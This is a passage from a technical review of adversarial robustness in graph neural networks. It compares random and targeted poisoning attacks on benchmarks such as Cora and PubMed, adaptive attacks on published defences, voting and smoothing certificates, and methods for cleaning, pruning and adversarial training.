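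When changes are weak, the second condition fails. Suppose a victim's prediction flips only after two of its neighbours change. Altering either one alone causes no error, so an attacker who counts errors has no reason to start with either. Measuring the loss or the margin avoids this problem because both reflect partial progress towards an error. But the loss also increases with further damage to nodes that are already misclassified, which is why the random-walk score needed a correction.

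One remedy is to keep several candidate sets at once. Fang and colleagues tested an attack that kept the ten best sets of links at each step and tried extending each of them. It made a GCN misclassify 96.8% of victims on Cora, compared with 93.6% for the greedy version. The figures were 95.3% and 93.4% on Citeseer, and 98.4% and 98.0% on PubMed. The broader search also used a short list of links twice as long, which may explain some of this small gain.

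Greedy picking may do well here because good sets tend to contain good single links. For one victim on Cora, Fang and colleagues checked combinations of links from the short list. The best pair included the best single link, and the best set of three included the best pair. Returns also diminished quickly, as the first link lowered the model's confidence in the correct class by 0.32, the second by another 0.12 and the third by 0.03.

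Chen and colleagues ranked nodes by influence to choose which to delete, and they scored each node only once, on the intact graph. This is simpler than a greedy search, which would rescore the remaining nodes after each deletion and might find a more damaging set of the same size.

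## What does each kind of test reveal about a model's sensitivity?

Random corruption measures how much accuracy a model loses on average, while a planned attack searches for the most it can lose. To define both, fix a graph, a training procedure and a budget of $m$ changes of one type, such as deleting $m$ labelled nodes. Let $D(S)$ be the accuracy lost when someone makes the changes in set $S$ and retrains the model, averaged over training runs. The average and worst-case sensitivity are then

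$$\bar D(m) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S_m|}\sum_{S \in \mathcal S_m} D(S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\max}(m) = \max_{S \in \mathcal S_m} D(S)$$

where $\mathcal S_m$ contains every set of $m$ allowed changes. In the earlier six-node example, the average loss is 30 points for one deletion and 50 for two, while the worst losses are 50 and 100.

The average is easy to estimate. If $D(S)$ has a standard deviation of $s$ across sets, the mean of $k$ random draws has a typical error of $s/\sqrt{k}$, so 25 draws cut the error to a fifth of $s$. The maximum has no such shortcut. An attack finds one damaging set, and a better attack might find a worse one, so its result is only a lower bound on $D_{\max}$. (Certificates, which are proofs about every possible set, bound it from the other side.)

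### Large gaps and small ones

Suppose the effects of deleting labelled nodes add up, and that deleting any one of 10 of Cora's 140 labelled nodes lowers accuracy by one point, while deleting any of the others has no effect. Deleting 7 nodes at random then lowers accuracy by half a point on average, and deleting 7 of the 10 influential nodes lowers it by 7 points. If each of the 140 deletions lowered accuracy by a fourteenth of a point instead, both losses would be half a point. The average loss from random deletion can't distinguish these two models, because it depends only on the mean effect per node.

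A large gap therefore usually means that a few elements account for much of the effect. It can also arise when no single element matters much but some combinations do. For example, the 20 labels of one class might be interchangeable, so that losing most of them does harm even though losing any one does not.

A small gap is harder to interpret because the influence may be spread out or the attack may be weak. Wu, Chow and colleagues (2024) ran seven poisoning attacks with the same edge budgets in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction*. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN, averaged over five runs. NEA attacks node embeddings, and PGD treats each possible edge change as a number between 0 and 1 that it adjusts gradually.

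| Attack | Cora, 2% of edges | Cora, 5% | Cora, 10% | PubMed, 5% | PubMed, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| NEA | 83.2% | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 84.3% |
| DICE | 83.4% | 82.0% | 80.6% | 85.2% | 83.4% |
| PRBCD | 83.2% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 83.4% | 81.5% |
| STRG-Heuristic | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.2% | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| PGD | 81.7% | 78.2% | 74.8% | 81.3% | 78.1% |
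| GraD | 80.6% | 76.3% | 72.5% | 77.7% | 65.9% |
| Metattack | 81.3% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 78.1% | 62.8% |

Someone who ran only NEA would conclude that changing 5% of Cora's edges causes a 1.6-point drop, when the worst-case drop is at least 9.6 points. No single attack is always the strongest. GraD does the most damage on Cora at 2% and on PubMed at 5%, and Metattack does the most in the other three columns.

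The measured gap between targeted and random damage can even be negative. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, retrained eight GNN designs on poisoned graphs. SGC scored 79.1% on clean PubMed, 80.4% after Metattack changed 5% of the edges, and 74.5% after random changes at the same rate. The most damaging set of changes must do at least as much harm as the average random set, so either Metattack didn't find the damaging sets or the figures are unreliable. Both seem possible, though the accuracies are averages over ten runs. They are reported without a measure of spread, and random changes to Cora apparently raised GraphSAGE's accuracy by six points.

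### Attacks designed for the defence

Lower bounds are especially loose for defended models, because most researchers plan the attack on an ordinary GCN and apply the altered graph to the defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, tested how much this matters. They categorised 49 published defences and chose seven popular ones before running any experiments. They tuned each one to be more robust without changing its accuracy on clean data, then attacked it with full knowledge of the model, its weights and the data.

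One of the seven defenses, SVD-GCN, replaces the table of edges with an approximation that keeps only the graph's main patterns, which filters out most of Nettack's changes. The adapted attack scores each possible change by how well it fits those patterns and picks changes that will survive the filter. On Cora-ML, changing 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 24%. A first working version of this attack took about three days to develop, while one for Jaccard-GCN, which deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features, took half an hour.

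For each budget $b$, Mujkanovic and colleagues kept the strongest attack they had found and recorded the remaining accuracy $c(b)$. They then compared the resulting curve with $a_{\text{MLP}}$, the accuracy of a network that ignores links:

$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

The area stops at $b_0$, where the curve drops to $a_{\text{MLP}}$, because beyond that point the owner would do better to discard the graph. Adapted attacks reduced this area, and a similar one for attacks on single victims, by 40% on average. The 40% is a relative reduction in the robustness score, not a 40-point loss of accuracy. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings. GRAND trains on randomly altered features, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours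 with something closer to a median.

The most effective changes also depended on the defence. Adding links does the most harm to an ordinary GCN, but deleting them was disproportionately effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. For GNNGuard, a likely reason is that it already discounts links between dissimilar nodes, the kind attackers usually add. How well a defence works can also depend on the attack. When Wu, Chow and colleagues removed some of the links from a poisoned graph before training, they undid much of the damage from Metattack and GraD but little of the damage from PGD and PRBCD.

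Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them isn't robust in the worst case. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed to attack it. *GPromptShield* (2026) uses a version of this test with about 2,700 graphs, covering five data splits and budgets from 0 to 15%.

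Ngo and colleagues ran a benchmark of more than 453,000 experiments on seven attacks and eight defences, and also found that attacks performed very differently under the same protocol. But their low error rates for Nettack against GNNGuard are only a loose lower bound on the error an attack could cause, because Nettack's surrogate model doesn't include the defence.

Adapted attacks are designed with full knowledge of the model, which few real attackers have. Their results are better evidence of how badly the model could fail than of what an outsider is likely to achieve.

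### Average and worst case in stability theory

Theorists also distinguish average from worst-case stability, but their average may be a different quantity from $\bar D(m)$. For example, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, fix the trained model and one set of edge changes, and average over possible node features. Their results therefore concern evasion rather than poisoning.

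Let $E$ be the difference between the tables of neighbour weights before and after the change, and let $x$ hold one feature for every node. The change in the model's smoothed features is $Ex$. Earlier theory looked for the largest value of $\lVert Ex\rVert^2$ over all $x$ of length 1. Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the expected value,

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert Ex\rVert^2 = \text{tr}\big(E K E^\top\big)$$

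where $K_{uv}$ is the average product of the features of nodes $u$ and $v$.

Worst-case and average sensitivity can differ greatly. Suppose each node adds up its neighbours' numbers, the graph has 2,708 nodes, and someone adds one edge. The worst-case sensitivity is 1, which requires a feature that is zero everywhere except at the two ends of that edge. For random features of the same length, the average is 2/2,708, or about 0.0007. A worst-case guarantee may therefore depend mostly on features that no real graph has.

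The formula also shows why concentrating changes on one node can increase their effect. If every $K_{uu}$ is 1, two changed edges with no node in common give an expected value of 4. If the edges share a node and their other ends $v$ and $v'$ have $K_{vv'} = 0.8$, adding both gives $4 + 2 \times 0.8 = 5.6$. Adding one and deleting the other gives only 2.4, because the effects partly cancel. If $K_{vv'} = -0.8$, as might happen when $v$ and $v'$ belong to different classes, adding both gives 2.4, and adding one and deleting the other gives 5.6. This offers a reason for DICE's rule, but in the formula the benefit arises only when the changes share a node.

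Zhang and colleagues turned the formula into an attack, Prob-PGD, and changed 1,000 of Cora's edges. A fixed GCN's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.9%, compared with 78.3% for random changes and 78.5% for an attack based on the worst-case measure. The GCN's sensitivity is less evenly spread over the graph than these results alone suggest, since the partial attack by Zhu and colleagues lowered a fixed GCN's accuracy by almost 16 points with about a quarter as many changes. Prob-PGD doesn't use the labels. It is designed to move the representations as far as possible, but a representation can move a long way without crossing a class boundary. On a simplified GIN, where that movement was much larger, the same attack lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 56.7%, while random changes lowered it to 71.8%.

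### When the correct answer changes

Every comparison so far counts a prediction as wrong if it no longer matches the original label. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, object that enough changes to a node's links may change its correct class. A model that keeps its old prediction is then wrong, an error they call over-robustness.

Testing this requires knowing the right answer for an altered graph, so they generated artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes have a 0.63% chance of a link if they are in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they are not, which gives each node about as many links of each type as in Cora. Because they know the rules that generated the graphs, they can calculate the most likely class of any node exactly.

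Each link to a node of a given class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by $0.63/0.15$, or 4.2. If a node has three neighbours from class A and one from class B, the odds are about $4.2^2$, or 18 to 1, in favour of A, before considering its features. Two more links to class B make the odds even. A third makes them 4.2 to 1 in favour of B, and only strong evidence from the features could then justify still choosing A.

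The table gives the share of nodes whose most likely class changes when an attacker links them to nodes of the other class. The columns differ in how informative the features are, measured by the best accuracy possible without the links.

| Links added | Features alone: 68.4% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
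| 4 | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| Two more than the node already has | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The last row uses the same limit as Nettack's original tests. If the features are weak, the correct answer could change for almost every node attacked within that limit, and some of the "errors" in such tests may be reasonable predictions.

Gosch and colleagues calculated how much of the usual robustness score came from over-robustness, meaning predictions that stayed the same when they should have changed. For a GCN with weak features, the share was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack. Spreading the known labels along the links and combining them with the GCN's predictions reduced the share under the weak attack to 20.9%. Under strong attacks, the models ranked in the same order with or without a correction for over-robustness, but under weak attacks the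 correction could change the order considerably.

The objection is stronger when the altered links are genuine. A user who joins a new group of friends may belong in a new category. But a forged citation doesn't change what a paper is about, so the correct prediction stays the same even if the altered data favour another topic. The objection is also weaker when a small budget of changes is spread over a whole graph, though an overall limit of 5% still lets an attacker concentrate many changes on a few nodes. All these tests measure evasion, and nobody can calculate the correct answer in this way on real graphs.

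### Architecture and depth

The choice of test also affects which GNN design appears most robust. The table gives results from Wu, Cui and colleagues before and after Metattack changed 10% of the edges. APPNP makes a prediction for each node, then spreads the predictions through the graph, repeatedly mixing each node's original prediction back in. AirGNN is a related design. ChebNet is an earlier design related to the GCN, and each of its layers gathers information from nodes several links away.

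| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.5% → 64.6% | 67.1% → 55.4% | 78.2% → 73.3% | 87.0% → 60.9% |
| GAT | 75.5% → 64.7% | 67.2% → 58.8% | 78.4% → 73.5% | 91.7% → 70.5% |
| APPNP | 76.2% → 66.0% | 68.5% → 58.9% | 79.3% → 76.5% | 92.1% → 80.2% |
| AirGNN | 76.6% → 67.6% | 69.7% → 61.3% | 79.6% → 76.4% | 87.5% → 69.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 66.2% → 60.3% | 64.7% → 56.2% | 77.7% → 68.9% | 65.1% → 48.8% |
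| ChebNet | 59.3% → 52.7% | 53.0% → 50.1% | 74.0% → 61.0% | 49.2% → 33.9% |

Wu, Cui and colleagues recommend APPNP and AirGNN, whose robustness they attribute to relying less on any single link, and call GraphSAGE highly vulnerable. They rank the models by accuracy after the attack, which depends on both a model's sensitivity and its accuracy beforehand. On Cora, GraphSAGE lost 5.9 points of accuracy, less than any other model in the table, while APPNP lost 10.2. The evidence for APPNP is much stronger on Photo, where it had the highest accuracy before the attack and lost the least.

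The ranking changes again when an attack targets individual nodes. A model can withstand random changes and an attack on the whole graph but still often misclassify nodes that an attacker targets. AirGNN kept 78.5% accuracy on PubMed when Metattack changed 5% of the edges, but classified only 30% of the targeted nodes correctly when Nettack made two changes to each.

Wu, Cui and colleagues measured capacity by the number of layers and compared GCNs with two, three and four layers under Metattack. With labels on 10% of Cora, accuracy first rose with depth and then fell. When they gave deeper models more training data, accuracy rose with depth on all four graphs. They conclude that larger models are more robust if they have enough data. However, their results for Cora show that more labels improve accuracy at any depth, so the second test can't separate the effect of depth from the effect of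 more labels. Separating them would require comparing all three depths at each amount of training data.

### Dropping nodes after training

A dropping curve shows a model's accuracy as nodes are deleted in order of their estimated value. For the PC-Winter curves described earlier, the model was retrained after each deletion. In *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the trained model's weights fixed and delete neighbours of the test nodes. This isolates the effect on predictions of losing those neighbours' messages.

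The difficulty is that valuing these neighbours by accuracy would require the test labels. Chi, Wu and colleagues instead describe each set $S$ of neighbours by quantities that need no test labels, such as the model's average confidence and how similar linked nodes are. If $x(S)$ holds these quantities and $w^\top x(S)$ is the estimated accuracy, then the Shapley value of neighbour $i$ is

$$\phi_i = w^\top \psi_i$$

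where $\psi_i$ holds the neighbour's Shapley value for each quantity separately. They find the weights $w$ on a validation graph, where the labels are known, by matching these estimates to the true Shapley values. They then apply the same weights to the test graph.

They summarise each curve by the area under it. A lower area should mean a better ranking, since deleting the most valuable nodes first should make accuracy fall early. But when discussing the results, they also praise the method for keeping accuracy higher as nodes disappear, which would count against it by that standard. Their listed baselines are other ways to estimate accuracy without labels, and none is a random order, so the areas don't measure the gap between chosen and random deletion.

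The area can also mislead anyone interested in small budgets. Suppose one ranking lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% over the first tenth of the deletions and has no further effect. Another has no effect until half the nodes are gone, when accuracy drops to 30%. The average heights of the two curves are 61% and 55%, so the second ranking appears more damaging, although it is useless to an attacker who can delete only a tenth of the nodes.

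### Rules for a fair comparison

Chosen and random changes should use the same unit and budget. For node deletion, reporting the number of edges removed also helps, because chosen nodes may have more edges than random ones. If they have twice as many, the difference in results may partly come from removing more edges.

To measure poisoning, researchers should retrain the model from scratch on each altered graph, using several random starting points. Tests with fixed weights miss the damage done through training, which was nearly all of the damage from Metattack. Random and chosen changes need the same number of training runs so that neither result is noisier.

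Results should cover several data splits, with new random sets and a newly planned attack for each. When a graph has only 60 or 140 labelled nodes, a single split may contain a few irreplaceable ones, and the gap between the attack and the random sets would then reflect that split more than the model.

The random baseline should delete the same number of labelled nodes from each class. Otherwise an unlucky draw may strip one class of its labels, and the baseline will mix that effect with the ordinary loss of data. A second baseline should delete as many nodes from each class as the attack does, so that any remaining gap between it and the attack comes from which nodes the attacker chose within each class.

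The worst of many random draws should be reported alongside the random average and the attack. With 59 independent draws, the chance that at least one falls among the most damaging 5% of all sets is $1 - 0.95^{59}$, or 95%. If an attack does no more damage than the worst draw, choosing the set deliberately has added little, even if the attack easily beats the average. Researchers need to retrain the model for the worst set with new random starting points before recording its score, because picking the lowest of 59 noisy results exaggerates the damage. If every set were equally harmful and each measurement had a standard deviation of half a point, the lowest result would still fall more than a point below the average.

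## Can a model be guaranteed to withstand deletion and corruption?

A model can be guaranteed to withstand deletion and corruption, but only within small attack budgets and only for some kinds of change. The two main certificates against poisoning cover added and deleted edges, false labels, and the addition or deletion of unlabelled nodes. Neither covers the complete deletion of labelled nodes, the attack that reduced a GCN's performance on Cora by more than 20 points.

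Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction. Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions provably can't change within the budget.

### Dividing the graph and taking a vote

One way to get such a guarantee is to split the training graph into parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. If each change to the data can reach only a few parts, it can alter only a few votes.

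Suppose 60 models vote 41 to 19 for class A over class B. In the worst case, every vote the attacker alters moves from A to B, so the lead shrinks by two each time. After ten altered votes the result is 31 to 29, and A still wins. An eleventh makes it 30 to 30. If $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the votes for the top two classes, the number of altered votes that the prediction can withstand is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

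where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the leader. In the example, $r$ is 10 or 11.

The proof holds regardless of how the attacker picks the changes or how much they know. It requires that identical data always produce an identical model, so the owner has to fix the random starting point of each training run.

### How many votes can one change alter?

PGNNCert, the method in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, applies this to GNNs. Every part keeps all the nodes, features and known labels, but only some of the edges. A hash function assigns each edge to a part. It is a fixed rule that turns the ID numbers of the edge's two nodes into a seemingly arbitrary integer. It uses nothing else from the graph, so adding one edge never moves another to a different part.

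PGNNCert can split the edges in two ways. The edge-based split puts each edge in one part. The node-based split turns each edge into two one-way links, then puts all the links leaving a node in the same part, so each node sends messages in only one part, however many neighbours it has. The table shows the maximum number of votes that one change can alter in node classification.

| Change | Edge-based split | Node-based split |
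|---|---|---|
| Adding or deleting an edge | 1 | 2 |
| Adding or deleting an unlabelled node with $d$ links | $d$ | 1 |

With ten votes to spare, the edge-based split withstands ten changed edges, or the deletion of one node with ten links. It guarantees nothing if the attacker deletes a node with 11 links. The node-based split withstands only five changed edges, but it withstands the deletion of ten nodes, however many links they have.

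PGNNCert's tests used 30% of the nodes for training and, by default, 50 parts. With 50 parts, no guarantee can extend beyond 25 altered votes, because 25 changes turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. On Cora-ML with 60 parts and the node-based split, certified accuracy was 58.8% at 25 altered votes, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 67.5%. By the count above, the guarantee at 25 votes covers 25 unlabelled nodes or 12 edges, which is 0.8% of the 2,995 nodes or 0.14% of the 8,416 edges in this version of Cora-ML. Many of the attacks described earlier changed 5% of the edges, which would be about 420 in this graph.

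Certified accuracy is a cautious estimate even within its attack budget, because it treats each test node separately, as if the attacker could use the whole budget against that node alone. A real attacker has to use one set of changes against all the targeted nodes.

Voting lowers ordinary accuracy by at most five points in these tests, which used GCNs.

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PubMed | Amazon Computers |
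|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GCN on the whole graph | 73% | 66% | 86% | 81% |
| Vote, edge-based split | 68% | 67% | 83% | 81% |
| Vote, node-based split | 68% | 67% | 85% | 81% |

When Metattack made 40 changes to Cora-ML, more than the guarantee covers, the voting model still scored 66.1%. This is weak evidence of extra robustness, since 40 changes is a small budget and Metattack optimizes its changes against a single model rather than a vote.

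### Labelled nodes are outside the proof

For node classification, PGNNCert's proof assumes that the nodes an attacker adds or deletes are not labelled training nodes. The voting argument depends on this assumption because every part contains all the training labels. Deleting one labelled node would remove a term from every model's loss and could change all 60 votes.

In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to PGNNCert's guarantee for altered features. They argue that the guarantee holds only for graph classification, because in node classification every node appears in every part. If the altered node has a label, its new features enter the training of all the models.

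An owner could fix both problems by placing each node, with its label and features, in a single part. Deleting any node would then alter at most one vote. But an edge would survive only if both its ends landed in the same part. With 60 parts, the proof would hold, but the models would be close to useless because Cora would keep about 90 of its 5,429 edges and each model would have two or three labelled nodes from which to learn seven classes.

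### Comparison with a model that ignores links

A network that classifies each paper by its words alone ignores the edges and other unlabelled nodes, so changing the edges or adding or deleting those nodes cannot affect its predictions. A certificate against such changes is therefore useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than this network's ordinary accuracy.

PGNNCert doesn't pass this test for edges. Gosch and colleagues compared its node-based version, using 60 parts, with a multilayer perceptron, and the perceptron was more accurate on every graph they tried. Splitting the graph probably explains much of the gap. If PGNNCert divides Cora-ML's 8,416 edges into 50 parts, each part has about 168 edges. These can connect at most 336 of the 2,995 nodes, so about 89% or more of the nodes in each part have no links.

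The perceptron can be hard to beat even without an attack. With labels on 30% of the nodes, Gosch and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.4% for the perceptron and 67.5% for an ordinary GCN on Citeseer. On Cora, the GCN reached 76.2% and the perceptron 67.8%, which leaves more room for a useful guarantee.

### Making up for scarce labels and edges

Voting certificates work better on images than on graphs because image datasets have more data to divide. The image dataset CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of 1,000 models still gets 50. Half of the test images are then provably classified correctly even with 392 false training labels. On Cora-ML, one GCN trained on all the labels was 78.8% accurate, but dividing the labels among 80 GCNs cut accuracy to about 40%.

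Gosch and colleagues deal with this by having each model generate some of its own training data. Their method, ST-GPA, can certify against false labels, changed edges or both. It assumes the features are clean and uses them in the hash that assigns labels and edges to parts.

For label poisoning, every model gets the whole graph but only its own share of the labels. It first spreads those labels along the edges:

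$$S^{(i+1)} = \alpha \tilde A S^{(i)} + (1-\alpha) Y$$

Here $Y$ holds the known labels, $\tilde A$ averages over neighbours, and each row of $S$ scores one node for every class. The last term keeps pulling the scores back towards the known labels. The highest-scoring nodes in each class, 50 by default, receive provisional labels. A GNN then trains on the enlarged set, and its most confident predictions are added as labels for a final round of training. A false label may spread widely within its own part but not beyond it, so it still affects only one vote.

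To defend against changed edges, each model uses all the labels but only a few edges. A first GNN makes rough predictions, and ST-GPA then links pairs of nodes that this GNN confidently places in the same class. ST-GPA can add 20 times as many links as the original graph has edges. A second GNN then trains on the denser graph.

The invented data allow many more parts, which raises the maximum guarantee. The maximums below assume a unanimous vote, so certified accuracy is zero beyond them and is usually well below ordinary accuracy before that.

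| Graph and type of change | Parts | Highest possible budget |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, labels | 80 | 40 of 843 training labels (4.7%) |
| PubMed, labels | 500 | 250 of 5,915 training labels (4.2%) |
| Cora-ML, edges | 800 | 400 of 7,981 edges (5.0%) |
| PubMed, edges | 800 | 400 of 44,324 edges (0.9%) |

Gosch and colleagues show most of their certified results as curves. In one comparison of three GNN designs, ordinary accuracy with the invented data was around 80% for the label certificate, 76% for the edge certificate and 67% for both. The perceptron scored 74.0% on Cora-ML and 73.1% on PubMed, so an edge certificate that starts at 76% can add only two or three points to what the perceptron already guarantees.

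They give exact figures for a two-class version of Cora-ML, where they compared ST-GPA with an earlier method, LabelCert. LabelCert calculates the exact worst case for an idealised, infinitely wide network, but this calculation is far too large to run on these multi-class graphs.

| Labels changed | ST-GPA | LabelCert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 68.7% ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2% ± 1.4 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

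The two methods perform about equally well. LabelCert can handle only 20 to 40 labels in total, so a 5% budget is one or two false labels. Changing a few labels is therefore enough to remove the guarantee for most nodes, even with two classes.

Certifying against both kinds of change is even harder. On the smaller graphs, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten parts, and hardly any predictions were guaranteed to withstand even one false label or changed edge.

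The joint certificate comes closer than PGNNCert to covering the deletion of a labelled node. Erasing the node's label changes at most one vote, and erasing its $d$ links changes at most $d$ more. But the node's features stay in every part, where a model may still give the node a provisional label, so removing the features too could affect every model.

ST-GPA depends on homophily, the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class. On artificial graphs, the invented data began to help when 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% of edges do.

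Training time is another limit. On the largest citation network timed, with 169,343 nodes, training one part took 68 seconds even when ST-GPA added only as many links as the graph already had. At that rate, training 800 parts one after another would take about 15 hours, although an owner could train them in parallel.

It is unclear how much these certificates understate a model's real robustness. Gosch and colleagues designed an attack on an ordinary GCN and applied the altered graph to their 800-part model, whose accuracy barely changed. But nobody has yet designed a strong attack on the vote, which would have to account for both the split and hundreds of training runs.

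### Random deletion as protection

Instead of using a fixed split, randomised smoothing has the owner create many versions of the graph by randomly deleting or changing parts of it, get a prediction from each, and take the majority. This resembles DropEdge, but counting the votes makes a proof of robustness possible.

Suppose each draw deletes every node independently with probability 0.9, except the one to be classified, and the owner trains a new model on what remains. On the clean graph, 90% of the models vote for the right class. An attacker now adds five nodes. In $0.9^5$ of the draws, or 59%, all five are deleted, leaving a graph that a draw from the clean graph could have produced. Even if the models from all the other draws are wrong, the right class gets $0.59 \times 0.9$, or 53% of the votes, and still wins. With six added nodes, its guaranteed share falls to 48%, so a win is no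 longer guaranteed.

Deletion is easier to withstand. If the attacker deletes $r$ nodes, the models they leave behind are the ones that the clean graph would have produced in draws where those $r$ nodes happened to disappear. Such draws make up a share $0.9^r$ of the total. At worst, all the wrong votes, 10% of the total, fall among them, so the right class keeps at least

$$\frac{0.9^r - 0.1}{0.9^r}$$

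of the votes. This is 51% for $r = 15$ and 46% for $r = 16$. The same vote therefore withstands 15 deleted nodes but only five added ones.

In principle, this argument also covers labelled nodes, provided that each draw deletes their labels too, but keeping the models accurate would be difficult. Withstanding seven deletions, the number that lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 6.4 points, would require each draw to delete about 80% of the nodes. Each model would then have about 28 of Cora's 140 labels, or four per class, and 90% of the models would still have to predict the right class.

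Random edge additions are harder to handle. Cora has about 3.7 million unlinked pairs of nodes, so linking 1% of them would add nearly seven false edges for every real one. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, 2020) therefore uses separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2022) deletes edges and hides nodes at random, so messages from the attacker's nodes often fail to arrive.

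Both of those methods protect a trained model against changes to its input. To cover poisoning, the owner has to repeat the whole process of training and prediction for each random draw. *Node-Aware Bi-Smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this for nodes that an attacker adds before training. In the comparison with PGNNCert, it used 1,000 draws, while PGNNCert uses 50 models by default. The smoothing guarantee also holds only with high probability, because a finite number of draws can only estimate the vote shares.

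In that comparison, each added node had five links. PGNNCert's node-based split had higher certified accuracy than every smoothing method. Its edge-based split, which can lose five votes to each added node, did worse than one of the two versions of bi-smoothing.

### Cleaning a poisoned graph

Defences without a proof can need much less computation and may withstand larger attack budgets, but their results apply only to the attacks they have been tested against. One approach is to find the attacker's changes and undo them before training. In *FocusedCleaner*, Zhu, Tong and colleagues (2022), a different team from the Zhu and colleagues behind the partial attack, first tested whether undoing the changes would restore accuracy. With a budget of 10% of Cora's edges, Metattack made 506 changes, 495 of them additions. As the team removed the added edges one by one, a GCN's accuracy returned to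 about its original level.

FocusedCleaner has to find these edges without seeing the clean graph. It runs an attack like Metattack in reverse:

1. Train a simplified GCN on the graph as it stands.
2. Flag nodes that look like victims, for example because their predicted classes differ from those of their neighbours.
3. Among the edges that touch a flagged node, estimate which deletion would most improve the model on the nodes that look normal.
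4. Delete that edge and repeat until the cleaning budget runs out.

Limiting the changes a cleaning method can make to a graph greatly affects how well it works. An earlier method, GASOLINE, could add or delete any edge. On Cora poisoned by Metattack, it found none of the false edges, and a GCN trained on its output scored 62.3%. When Zhu and colleagues allowed it only to delete edges, the score rose to 74.1%. Edges that were both deleted and false then made up 27.7% of all edges that were either deleted or false. FocusedCleaner generally did better on this measure than the other cleaners.

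The cleaner deleted 10% of the edges, whatever the size of the attack. If an attacker adds 5% more edges to Cora, the cleaner deletes about 530 edges when only 253 are false, so more than half of the edges it deletes must be genuine. If the attacker adds 25%, even perfect cleaning removes only half of the false edges.

Zhu and colleagues tested FocusedCleaner against two gradient-based attacks, Metattack and MinMax, which changed 5 to 25% of the edges. These attacks aren't designed to evade the cleaner, and they don't represent random noise. It is also of little help after a deletion attack, because it only removes edges and can't restore missing nodes or labels.

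### Pruning edges that look fragile

Pruning is similar, except that it removes edges that seem likely to harm the model, whether or not an attacker added them. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, trained a GCN on Citeseer and compared the original graph with one that linked nodes whose learned representations were similar. Edges between nodes that the model represented very differently tended to score as fragile. Wang deleted the most fragile 20% of edges and trained a new GCN.

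The attack then linked correctly classified test papers to similar-looking papers from other classes. Wang chose these links using the GCN trained on the original graph and added the same ones to the pruned graph. Wang did not retrain either model, so the test measures evasion.

| Edges added | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
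| 14.9% (the most the attack could find) | 66.2% | 66.3% |

The pruned model's accuracy hardly changes under attack, so Wang concludes that pruning improves robustness. But even before an attack, the pruned model is 2.2 points less accurate than the original, which is as much accuracy as the original loses under the strongest attack. The pruned model is less accurate than the original at every attack budget except the largest, where it is only 0.1 points more accurate.

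The test included no random noise and no attack planned on the pruned graph. It also lacked a control that removed a random 20% of the edges, so it can't show whether the fragility score caused the stability. A model with fewer genuine edges may depend less on edges in general.

### Training against false labels

Adversarial training exposes a model to harmful changes while it learns. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) proposes CoLAT, a method that does this with labels. It trains a separate GNN, the detector, to give linked nodes similar representations if they share a label and different ones if they don't. A labelled node that fits badly with its neighbours gets a high score. CoLAT changes the labels of the highest-scoring nodes to whichever class most increases the main model's loss, trains the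 main model on the result, and repeats. Each round changes 3 to 10% of the labels.

Some of these changes happen to correct false labels. In one run on Cora-ML with 28 false labels, CoLAT corrected 10, changed 7 others to another wrong class, and mislabeled 13 nodes that had been labeled correctly. Accuracy still rose by 12%. In another run it corrected none, and accuracy rose by 10%, so the benefit doesn't come only from corrections.

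The table shows accuracy under SMulti, an attack that selects false labels for graphs with several classes. Each graph has the usual 20 training labels per class.

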